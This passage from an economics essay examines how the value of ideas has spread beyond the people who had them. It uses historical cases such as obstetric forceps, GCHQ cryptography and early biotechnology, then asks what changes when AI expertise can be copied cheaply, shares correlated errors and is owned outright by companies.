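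Some of the gains from an invention go to the inventor's boss. In *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) studied how the gains are divided inside a company. They linked Finnish income records to patent applications and to the intelligence tests that Finnish men take during military service. They matched each inventor with a man who had never invented anything or worked alongside an inventor, and who was similar in age, education, test score, region and size of employer. They did the same for the inventor's coworkers and for entrepreneurs, defined as people who owned at least half of the company. Then they tracked everyone's wages from five years before the patent application to ten years after it.

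Inventors earned about 5 percent more after the patent application, and their wages had already risen by about 4 percent in the four years before it. Entrepreneurs' income rose by about 28 percent, while office workers and manual workers each gained about 2 percent. Aghion and colleagues calculated that inventors received 8 percent of the total gains at a typical innovating company, entrepreneurs 45 percent, manual workers 26 percent and office workers 22 percent.

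The inventors' share is small because there are so few of them. In a company with one inventor and 50 coworkers on equal pay, the inventor's 5 percent gain is a twentieth of a salary, while the coworkers' gains of 2 percent each add up to a full salary.

The entrepreneurs' share is the least certain. When Aghion and colleagues left out companies with no record of staff numbers, which removed a fifth of the entrepreneurs, the estimated gain fell by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero. The division also covers only the wages of people working at the company, so it misses any gains to outside shareholders. The data cover only private-sector men born in 1961 or later, in one country.

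Nordhaus's 2.2 percent measures unusual profits, and the 8 percent from Aghion and colleagues measures wages, so multiplying them doesn't give the share of an invention's value that inventors keep. The Finnish study does give a reason for caution about premise 3, because value that an inventor doesn't keep can go to millions of customers, or a large part of it can go to one owner.

### How ideas get away from their inventors

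Scientists give away most of what they discover, and Merton explained why. A scientist can't make a living by charging people to use a theorem, but she can be recognized as its discoverer if she tells everyone what it is. In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), Partha Dasgupta and Paul David showed how this arrangement helps universities. A university can't easily see how hard a researcher is thinking, but it can see who published a result first, and other experts will check the result. Rewarding the first to publish encourages researchers to work hard and disclose quickly. Dasgupta and David add that university and company scientists may do identical work and differ mainly in what they do with the results.

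Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy had an incentive to keep their methods secret. They competed in public contests by setting each other problems, and a man who lost could lose his pupils or his post. Scipione del Ferro of Bologna learned to solve an important type of cubic equation by about 1515. He told only a few people before he died in 1526, and the method didn't appear in print until Girolamo Cardano published it in 1545. The formula was as nonrival in 1515 as it is today, but that wasn't enough to make it spread widely. People publish for credit only if they want the credit and work in a system that gives it.

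Many scientists will accept lower pay to be able to publish. The best candidates tend to be offered both more money and more freedom, so Scott Stern (2004) compared the job offers that each young biologist had received. For a given person, the jobs that allowed more open science paid less. An employer who wants secrecy therefore normally has to offer higher pay.

Some scientists, however, would give up publishing for little or no money. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for nothing. Candidates who considered themselves highly able and those who had trained at top institutions asked for the most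 money.

In *The Price of Silence*, based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach argue that a company can keep its results secret at little cost by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but it will probably get weaker scientists. It will have trouble recruiting the best ones unless it lets them publish. Both surveys asked about hypothetical jobs, and people may act differently when a real salary is at stake. Still, they suggest that exceptional researchers have been the hardest to keep quiet, because they care more about publishing than others do and have other offers if an employer refuses.

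Those other offers also help unpublished ideas spread. An employer can own a researcher's patents and notebooks, but not the researcher's skill. Economists call this skill inalienable human capital, because nobody can separate it from its holder, who can always leave or refuse to work. In 1957 eight employees left William Shockley's semiconductor company in California, mostly because they couldn't stand how he ran it. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor and took their knowledge of silicon transistors with them. Two of them later founded Intel. The chemists who fled Germany in the 1930s brought their knowledge to America in the same way. Employers can slow this with contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor, but some places, including California, mostly refuse to enforce them.

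Teaching also depends on the person. Someone who can do only one thing at a time needs assistants, and they are of little use until they have learned part of what she knows. After that, they can leave too. A textbook can pass on what she can write down, but Waldinger's results on German mathematics students suggest that a good teacher adds a lot beyond textbooks.

Patent expiry, by contrast, depends on the idea and the law. A patent gives its owner the sole right to an invention, normally for 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor must publicly describe it in enough detail for other specialists to make it. When the patent runs out, anybody may use the invention, whatever the inventor prefers. Governments occasionally give others access earlier, as when a 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license Bell Labs' existing patents. But an owner can avoid all this by keeping the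 invention secret instead of patenting it, because a trade secret has no expiry date.

How easily rivals can imitate an idea depends mostly on the idea itself, especially on how much of it a customer can see. A chemist can analyze a pill to find out what is in it, but not what temperature the factory used. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) surveyed 100 American companies and found that rivals usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. They got some of it by taking products apart, but what economists call imitation also included getting information from newly hired staff, from suppliers and customers, and from engineers who talked to each other at meetings.

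Death destroys a person's skill, as Romer says, but it also ends their control over their field and over any secrets. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders moved into a field after its star died. Anyone who wants a secret to outlive them has to tell an heir, who may guard it less carefully or be less able to profit from it.

### Secrets that lasted

The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in England, kept an invention secret long after its inventor died. One of them had invented the obstetric forceps, a pair of curved blades that hold a baby's head so that a doctor can ease it out when labor stalls. The common alternative was to pull with hooks fastened in the child's head. According to White's 1878 lecture *The Obstetrical Forceps*, a member of the family was secretly using the forceps in the first half of the seventeenth century, but other doctors generally learned of them only in the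 first half of the eighteenth. Donaldson's *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps* (1912) says the family kept the secret for three or four generations.

The Chamberlens did try to sell their method. Phillips reports in *Men-Midwives of the past* that Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 to look for a buyer. To prove what he could do, he tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day. He failed, and the woman died of a ruptured uterus. He went home, built up a large practice and made a fortune. Gooch writes in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* that a later occupant of the family's old house in Essex found two bags of instruments and a petition to the House of Commons behind a trapdoor. In the petition, one of the Chamberlens lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that he would disclose his method for money.

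Anyone who had a good look at the forceps could have had them copied, so the Chamberlens' advantage depended entirely on hiding them. The family wanted fees more than the admiration of other doctors, and as a family business they had no employees who might leave. But they could attend only a tiny fraction of births. Keeping the secret gave them a large share of a small benefit, and for about a century most of the good the forceps could have done was lost.

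Researchers at GCHQ, the British government's signals intelligence agency, had no say in whether their work spread. Three of its employees, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, worked out the idea of public-key cryptography and ways to put it into practice. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. The publisher O'Reilly dates Ellis's internal report to 1970, Cocks's to 1973, and Williamson's to 1974 and 1976.

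Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this, published the idea in 1976. It is now the basis of most everyday security on the internet, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it released a paper by Ellis, who had died a few days earlier (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that the paper was the first of six internal papers written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

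The public learned of public-key cryptography six years after Ellis's report because Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently and published it. With GCHQ alone, the wait would have been 27 years. Independent discovery depends mainly on the idea, but it helps the public only if the second discoverer publishes. If Diffie and Hellman had also worked for an intelligence agency, their version would have been secret too.

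The Medallion fund has kept its methods mostly secret by paying its employees well. It belongs to Renaissance Technologies, an investment company that the mathematician James Simons founded and staffed largely with mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund earned an average of about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and more than $100 billion in total.

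A trading method is nonrival, but the people who use it compete for the same profit. Once enough money is traded on a pattern in prices, the pattern disappears, so Renaissance would destroy the value of its methods by publishing them. Rivals can see prices move but can't easily tell which trades were Medallion's or why Renaissance made them. Renaissance's scientists are as free to quit as any others, but quitting is very expensive. They can invest in Medallion, which has long been closed to outside investors, and anyone who leaves gives up one of the best investments in the world. They also sign agreements not to disclose what they know, and when two researchers left for a competitor, Renaissance sued.

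In this case premise 3 seems to be false. The owners and staff kept most of the gains, many of which came from other traders' losses, and it isn't clear how much anybody else benefited.

We can't tell from three cases how often ideas stay hidden. A secret that never came out leaves nothing to study, and if somebody else later found the same thing, historians will usually credit the later discoverer. So there were probably more long-kept secrets than we know about. The cases do show that an idea stayed secret only while everybody who understood it either preferred silence or had no choice.

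### The stars of early biotechnology

An idea can also stay with a few people even when nobody hides it. *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) summarizes a long project in which researchers identified 327 star scientists around the world. By 1990, each had reported more than 40 genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles about such discoveries. The researchers also recorded all the stars' coauthors and every American company that had entered biotechnology.

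In the United States, biotechnology companies started up where and when the stars were publishing. Zucker, Darby and Jeff Armstrong used data on California companies to test whether this was because local people learned of the stars' work first, and for free, through informal contact. Companies near universities with stars did seem to have more products in development, but the whole advantage came from those whose own scientists had written papers with a star. By 1985, nine of the ten new American biotechnology companies that later became the most valuable had written papers with stars.

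Zucker and Darby conclude that new knowledge of this sort is partly tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down and have to learn it by working beside somebody who has it. Evidence from Japan provides some support. Professors at Japanese national universities could not start companies on the side, so companies sent employees to work in the stars' laboratories. The collaborations seem to have helped companies about as much as in America, but the benefits were much less concentrated around the universities, because the employees took what they had learned back to wherever their companies were.

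Zucker and Darby's earlier *Virtuous Circles of Productivity* (1995) describes the stars as especially protective of their ideas in the first years and more inclined to collaborate within their own institutions, which slowed the spread of their knowledge to other scientists. It estimates that the stars' expertise remained extraordinarily valuable for some 10 to 15 years after 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the founding discovery, a method for splicing genes. Legal barriers can't explain most of this, because Stanford University licensed Cohen and Boyer's patents to any company for a fairly modest fee. Eventually graduate programs taught the techniques to everybody, and knowing them earned no more than the normal return on an education.

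These results are mostly correlations. Companies that were already promising may have found it easier to attract a star, so the joint papers may have been as much a sign of success as a cause of it. The stars could also have contributed money, contacts or prestige. Zucker and Darby found that stars published more papers, and more highly cited ones, while tied to a company than before or after, but this measures the scientists' performance rather than the companies'.

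They present their findings as a challenge to growth theories like Romer's, which treat a discovery like software that anybody can copy once it exists. Romer himself distinguished designs from skills, so the findings don't refute him. The disagreement is about how much of a new discovery is design rather than skill. In early biotechnology a large part was skill, so the knowledge spread only as fast as a few hundred people were willing and able to teach it.

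### Whether competition would have been enough

Some economists would say that this puts too much weight on what researchers want. In their view, high profits attract rivals, who imitate or improve on the product, and the price falls even if nobody is generous or cares about credit. ITIF follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who called this creative destruction, and adds that the profits from one innovation help pay for the next. Nordhaus's estimate that an innovator's share shrinks by a fifth each year fits this account well. So do generic drugs, which become cheap after a patent expires even if everyone at the original company wanted to keep the price high.

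For products that rivals can buy and take apart, this view is probably right. The Chamberlens could not have kept the forceps secret for long if they had sold them in shops. It works less well for methods that an owner uses in private. Wealthy and capable rivals have not caught up with the Medallion fund in more than thirty years, despite a strong financial incentive to do so.

Competition also needs rivals who know enough to compete. They have mostly learned from published science, university teachers and former employees of other organizations. In a 2026 interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr said that much innovation recombines existing ideas, and that people can't recombine ideas they don't know about. Mokyr, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for his work on what sustains growth, is optimistic about technology. He worries much more about whether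 newcomers will still be able to challenge dominant companies.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the spread of ideas, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment. Patent expiry, imitation and independent discovery would spread some ideas no matter who had them. But the other causes all depended on people who wanted recognition, needed students, could resign and eventually died, and even imitation and rediscovery relied on such people more than they appear to. Premise 3 held largely because of what human researchers wanted and could insist on. Employers who wanted the best researchers usually had to let them publish, and could not stop them from leaving with what they knew.

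## What changes when expertise can be copied

In Romer's terms, a researcher's designs are nonrival but her skill is rival. A trained AI model is a skill in the form of a file, so people can now copy the ability to produce ideas as easily as they copy a published design.

Premise 5 holds that copied expert AI shares the features that made the other premises true, but several of those features came from the difficulty of copying skill, especially tacit skill. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs retell how a Japanese company was developing a home bread-making machine in 1985. The bread baked unevenly, and X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded dough didn't explain why. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, spent months learning from the head baker of an Osaka hotel, and then she and the engineers took another year to build the baker's twisting stretch into the machine.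 AI models also have tacit knowledge, since nobody can fully explain how they do what they do, but copying a model's file to a second computer copies all of that knowledge without anyone having to explain it.

### What one more instance needs

To run a model, a company needs the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and chips to do arithmetic with them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, at the time the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch's index. Its trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

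To write one token, a rack of 72 linked chips has to read all 500 gigabytes of the model's parameters from memory, but it can use the same read to write the next token in hundreds of other conversations. The instances on a rack therefore share one set of parameters, and each needs only a small separate store for what it has read and written so far. For a conversation of 8,000 tokens, this store takes about 280 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the model.

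This sharing is why extra instances need so little additional hardware. Epoch AI's idealized formulas imply that a single instance running alone on a rack would generate about 1,150 tokens a second. If 869 instances shared the rack, each would still generate about 770, and the rack's total output would be nearly 580 times as high. Beyond that point, the chips have no spare capacity for arithmetic, and doubling the number of instances halves the speed of each. Real racks are slower but follow the same pattern.

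| | Another human expert | Another instance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Upbringing and education, again for every person | Training once for all instances, then chips and electricity |
| Delay | More than 20 years | Seconds or minutes, if chips are free |
| Lifespan | One career | As long as somebody keeps the file and runs it |
| Sharing what it learns | Teaching, writing and working side by side | Notes that other instances read, or further training that changes every later copy |

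Instances of a model don't automatically share everything they learn, because developers normally leave the parameters unchanged while a model is working. An instance that spends a week learning the quirks of one laboratory will lose that knowledge when the job ends, as a human postdoc would not, unless it leaves good notes or the developer trains the model on the records. But that training can do something no human teacher can, which is to give every later instance the knowledge from the start.

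### More, faster, better and working together

Talk of a "country of geniuses" tends to run four advantages together, and each helps with a different kind of problem.

More copies can work on more problems at once, but they don't help much with a single problem whose steps must be done in order. They also duplicate each other's effort, as human researchers do.

Faster copies help with steps that must be done in order, if those steps consist of thinking. A copy running at 50 times human speed could do ten years of thinking in about ten weeks, but a year-long drug trial would still take a year. Once all the chips in a rack are in use, its owner has to choose between running more copies and running them faster.

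Better copies can solve problems that weaker ones never would, no matter how many there were or how fast they worked. Tadepalli made this point about AI research when he doubted that any number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford.

Copies that coordinate can divide a project too large for any one of them. The historical record is least useful here, because no genius ever had a staff of equals with identical training. For now, people do much of the coordinating. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1 percent of its own daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents at once.

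### How many experts the chips can run

The usual way to convert computing power into a number of workers is a simple division:

expert-equivalents = tokens the chips can produce in a day / tokens needed for one expert's day of work

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI in October 2025. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. Epoch AI divided the 10²⁵ operations that OpenAI could do each day by that estimate and got roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. After also considering how much people used ChatGPT, it settled on about 19 trillion.

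The second number is much harder to estimate. If people think at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. (That is about 70 times the result of the brain-based method, not 500 times as Epoch AI wrote.)

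A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. In *Compute as People*, Casey Milkweed estimates that an hour of expert work takes half an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. At that rate, one chip running all day would do six eight-hour days of work. Epoch AI's central estimate implies about 15 such days.

These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in total, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the figure at about 1.7 million by the end of 2025. With everything else unchanged, that raises the estimate from 7 million workers to 11 million. These estimates cover only tasks that AI can already do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could replace 11 million employees.

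The cost of running a copied expert also depends on how much background each instance has to process. Epoch AI calculates that the world's stock of Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second for a model like Kimi if each request came with 8,000 tokens of background. With 128,000 tokens, which is more typical of long projects, the chips could generate only 500 million a second. An expert deep in a long project can therefore cost about 40 times as much per token to run as one answering short questions.

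For a single task, AI is usually much cheaper than a person. Epoch AI puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100, and the same work by GPT-5 at $1 to $10. But people use more AI when it is cheap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, the total would exceed $150,000 over 250 working days. The research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The agents still needed supervision, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

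Copies may not keep getting cheaper as fast as they have. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while several rough indicators suggest that demand grows about tenfold. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, people who want the best models for long projects will have to outbid each other for them.

### Where plentiful geniuses go

A company with only a few exceptional people has to decide which problems to give them. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model this choice and examine how it changes when AI geniuses become plentiful.

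The paper illustrates what it means by a genius with a story about von Neumann, who was asked how far a fly travels as it shuttles between two cyclists. The cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while the fly goes back and forth at 15 miles an hour until they meet. They meet after an hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. Most people who miss this shortcut have to add up an endless series of ever shorter trips. Von Neumann answered instantly, and when the questioner said he must have heard the trick before, he replied that he had simply summed the series. In the model, routine workers extrapolate from what people already know, and geniuses work out the answer from scratch.

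The model places questions along a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. Let d be the distance between a new question and the known answer. A routine worker's guess gets less reliable as d grows, and beyond a distance q it is too unreliable to use. A genius always gets the right answer, but has to put in more effort as d grows. The value of each one's answer is

routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero beyond q

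genius: 1 − ηd²

where η (eta) measures how costly it is for a genius to work far from what people know. AI geniuses follow the same formula with an η at least as high as the human one. The table shows the values when q is 0.25 and η is 2 for people and 3 for AI, numbers chosen only as an example.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
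| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A scarce human genius adds the most value at a distance of 0.25, where routine workers stop being useful. On closer questions, a routine worker would do nearly as well, and on more distant ones, the genius has to spend too much effort. So the model's manager sends the few geniuses to that boundary, or slightly inside it if η is high enough, and leaves the most distant questions unanswered.

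Then AI geniuses become available in unlimited numbers. At first the manager leaves the routine workers where they are and uses AI for everything else. Human geniuses still have an advantage over AI that grows with distance, from 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.25 at a distance of 0.5, so they move to the furthest questions. Later the manager reconsiders the routine work. AI does better than routine workers at every distance if its η is no more than 1/q², which is 16 in this example. AI could be eight times as costly as human geniuses at distant questions and still take over all the routine work.

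This is a useful account of how copied experts might displace ordinary ones, but human geniuses keep a role in it only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is never better than human geniuses. If AI had the lower η, people would have no advantage at any distance. That may already be true in parts of mathematics, where OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction unlike anything in the field. Answers in the model are also temporary, so a genius's discovery never becomes a known answer that routine workers could build on. Real discoveries do become known answers, which would create more routine work, though perhaps AI would do it.

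The model also assumes an effectively unlimited supply of AI geniuses, so computing power never runs short. In a comment on it, the economist Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, says that what happens to workers depends on what is scarce once AI is everywhere. He considers three cases:

- If computing power is scarcer than problems worth solving, people keep their jobs, because anyone who solves a problem saves some computing power.
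- If computing power is plentiful and AI can work without people, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The income goes to whoever owns the problems, meaning the opportunities to do paid work.
- If computing power is plentiful but every task still needs a person, for example to take legal responsibility, everyone has work and the income goes to labor. Wages become more equal because deep expertise adds less.

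Garicano's example of the third case is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. AI soon beat radiologists on some tests, yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs.

The second case also requires that new problems be expensive to set up. Suppose solving a problem brings $100 and AI solves 80 percent of them, so each attempt is worth $80. If turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt costs $30, companies will create tasks until they run out of computing power, which will then rent for the remaining $50 per attempt. If creating a task costs $90, nobody will create new ones, and AI will compete with people for the existing ones. Epoch AI's estimates of supply and demand suggest that the world of 2026 is still in the first case. An economy could move from one case to another without AI getting any smarter,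 because chips became more plentiful.

### Emulated minds and automated firms

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what copied experts would do to an economy. He supposes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a detailed simulation of it, which he calls an em. Employers would copy the most productive ems many times, so nearly all workers would be copies of fewer than a thousand people. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, and some would exist for only a few hours, to finish one task. Competition among copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em, and the economy would double every month or so.

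Hanson's workers, however, have human minds, so the copies would keep some of the motives that helped human ideas spread, while an AI model need not have any of them. An em of von Neumann would presumably want credit for his theorems and might resent working for a company he disliked.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies the idea to AI and says he isn't describing emulations. He thinks most people focus too much on how clever a single model will be and overlook what a company could do with many copies. He imagines Google running a million copies of its best engineer, copying whole teams that work well together, and replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one chief executive. A central copy would absorb what the others learned and send out new specialists. Good engineers would become cheap, but the company might spend $100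 billion a year on computing power for its most important decisions.

He also expects companies themselves to evolve faster. A successful company today can't reproduce itself because its abilities depend on particular people and their habits, but a company made of software could copy whatever worked. He gave only a 25 percent chance that this is roughly right.

Copies are cheap because of how models run. It is much less certain that one model could absorb what millions of copies have learned without losing or confusing a lot of it. And if copies of one executive make every decision in a company, they will repeat that executive's mistakes everywhere. He partly accepts this when he says that even a highly automated company needs profits and losses to show whether its plans are working.

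### When copies make the same mistakes

Groups of people often judge better than individuals because their errors partly cancel out. If a hundred farmers guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the average comes out close. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so their errors cancel less. The standard formula for how many independent judges they are worth is

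effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of copies and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It comes from comparing two averages. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. The average of N correlated judges has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number.

| Copies | Worth if ρ is 0.01 | Worth if ρ is 0.1 | Worth if ρ is 0.5 |
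|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of only 0.01, averaging the judgments of a million copies is about as accurate as averaging those of 100 independent judges. A billion copies would do no better, because averaging can't remove the errors they all share.

The formula applies only when copies answer the same question and somebody averages the answers, not when they divide up the work. If a million instances each translate a different page, they translate a million pages, even if they would all make the same mistakes. Most of what large organizations do is more like translating pages than averaging estimates. The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, for example, were useful separately, and nobody averaged them.

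Similarity does make copies worse at checking each other's work. Suppose a reviewer misses one error in ten. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1 percent of errors, but if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they would both miss 5.5 percent. Mathematicians can reduce this problem by using the proof checker Lean, which doesn't share the model's tendency to miss certain errors, but a biologist who asks one instance to review another's experimental plan has no equivalent tool.

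Copying one expert can also hurt the search for new ideas. Azoulay and his coauthors found that after a star scientist died, outsiders brought ideas into the field from elsewhere. A million copies of the star would include no outsiders. The copies could try far more approaches than one person could, but they would still miss any approach the model would never generate.

### How alike the answers are

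The best-known evidence that models think alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 questions with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every question 50 times. The main results cover 25 models. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar each pair of answers was, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 percent of the combinations of model and question, compared with only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions.

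Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another model helped less than one might expect. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models from Alibaba, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison with unrelated questions is too easy, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a style even if they express different ideas. The paper reuses many of the original answers and finds that pairs with different ideas typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent scoring above 0.8. Answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they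 were still more alike than pairs with different ideas, but the gap was smaller than the first comparison implied.

The original study also had no human answers for comparison, even though people have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most participants had used AI. When they tested 15 newer models, they still found a river in 80.5 percent of answers. The models clearly repeat certain ideas, but nobody yet knows how much more they do so than people.

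None of these scores can be used as ρ in the formula, because they measure how similar the answers are, not how often models make the same errors. For example, two correct solutions to an equation should be similar, even though neither contains an error.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined whether the range of topics scientists study narrows when they use AI. They searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, the researchers placed papers on a map of topics, where similar papers lie close together, and compared how much of the map batches of papers covered.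 The range of topics was 4.63 percent smaller with AI. Scientists who followed up on the AI papers also engaged with one another 22 percent less.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, which is enough to explain the narrowing. It shouldn't be blamed on copies thinking alike, because most of the period came before chatbots, when AI in science mainly meant programs for finding patterns in data. The narrowing is also small compared with the increase in output. If AI users write three times as many papers, they could cover more topics in total even though each batch of papers covers slightly fewer.

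*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports a more favorable result. Among more than a million papers, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with later citations. This result is compatible with the narrowing, because each paper can be unusual compared with older work even if many of them cluster around the same few topics. Both studies show correlations, and ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI.

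### Where more variety could come from

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would say and then avoid it. The poet's answers were more than three times as varied by one measure of the spread of meanings. The most common idea also fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Better prompts seem to make the most common idea less frequent more easily than they produce new ideas.

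Specialized training might do more. A company could train one copy on chemistry and another on the history of medicine, so that they start with different knowledge, much as outsiders do. Ding and colleagues found that scientists who adapted AI models to their own problems introduced more new concepts than scientists who used existing models as tools. The latter mostly found new combinations of known concepts. This suggests that specialization helps, although the scientists who adapted models may have been more inventive to begin with. Jiang and colleagues also want developers to train models for variety from the start, so that users don't have to work to get it.

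Rival models add variety only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose the errors of copies of one model have a correlation of 0.5, so that a large number of copies is worth about two independent judges. Large numbers of copies of five rival models are worth about three judges if errors from different models have a correlation of 0.3, and about seven if that correlation is only 0.05. Jiang and colleagues suspect that different developers' models resemble each other partly because they train on overlapping data or on text that other models wrote. Five companies' models trained on the same sources may therefore provide little more independent judgment than one company's model.

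## What changes when expertise is owned

A company that trains a closed model, one whose file it doesn't publish, owns every copy. It decides who may run them and on what terms, and it can keep secret anything its own instances find. No employer had that much control over von Neumann. Premise 3 held largely because human researchers could insist on publishing and could take their skill elsewhere, and an AI model can do neither. How widely the gains spread will depend on competition, the law and what the owner wants.

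### Skill that can walk out

In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, Hart and Moore (1994) analyze how investors are disadvantaged because nobody can own another person's skill. They imagine an entrepreneur who has a profitable project but can't afford the equipment for it. An investor pays for the equipment in return for a share of the income. If the entrepreneur breaks the agreement, the investor can take the equipment but can't make him work.

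In an example from Hart and Moore, a project earns 10 a year and the equipment is worthless without the entrepreneur. He can credibly promise the investor 8 for the coming year, because if he refuses to pay at the end of the year, the investor can seize the whole 10. But if he also promises 8 for the following year, he can threaten to quit when that year begins. Neither side would then earn anything, so they renegotiate and split the 10 evenly. The investor gets 13 over the two years instead of the promised 16. Investors foresee this, so some projects that would have paid for themselves never get funded.

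The threat works only because the entrepreneur is hard to replace. If the investor could replace him with an AI system and still earn 9 a year after paying for chips and electricity, the entrepreneur could demand no more than 1. If the project's expertise were an AI model whose file the investor could seize along with the equipment, there would be nobody to bargain with. Chatterji and colleagues expect some human capital to turn into machine capital that companies can buy and sell.

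Ownership also makes expertise easier to finance. A company can spend $1 billion on training a model because it owns the model and controls how it is used. Nobody would spend that much on educating one child in return for a share of her future income, partly because she might choose work that pays little.

Several decisions then pass from the expert to the owner:

| Decision | Human researcher | Closed AI model |
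|---|---|---|
| What to work on | The researcher can bargain or refuse | The owner decides, or a customer on the owner's terms |
| Whether to publish | The best researchers often insist on it | The owner decides, or the customer who paid for the work |
| Whether rivals get the skill | The researcher can change employers | The owner can sell access, publish the file or do neither |
| Who gets paid | The researcher draws a salary | The owner charges for running time |

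Models do refuse some requests, mostly because their developers trained them to. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a person always chooses the goal that a machine-learning system trains toward. Training is imprecise, so owners don't always get the behavior they want, but they don't have to offer a model credit or higher pay to keep it.

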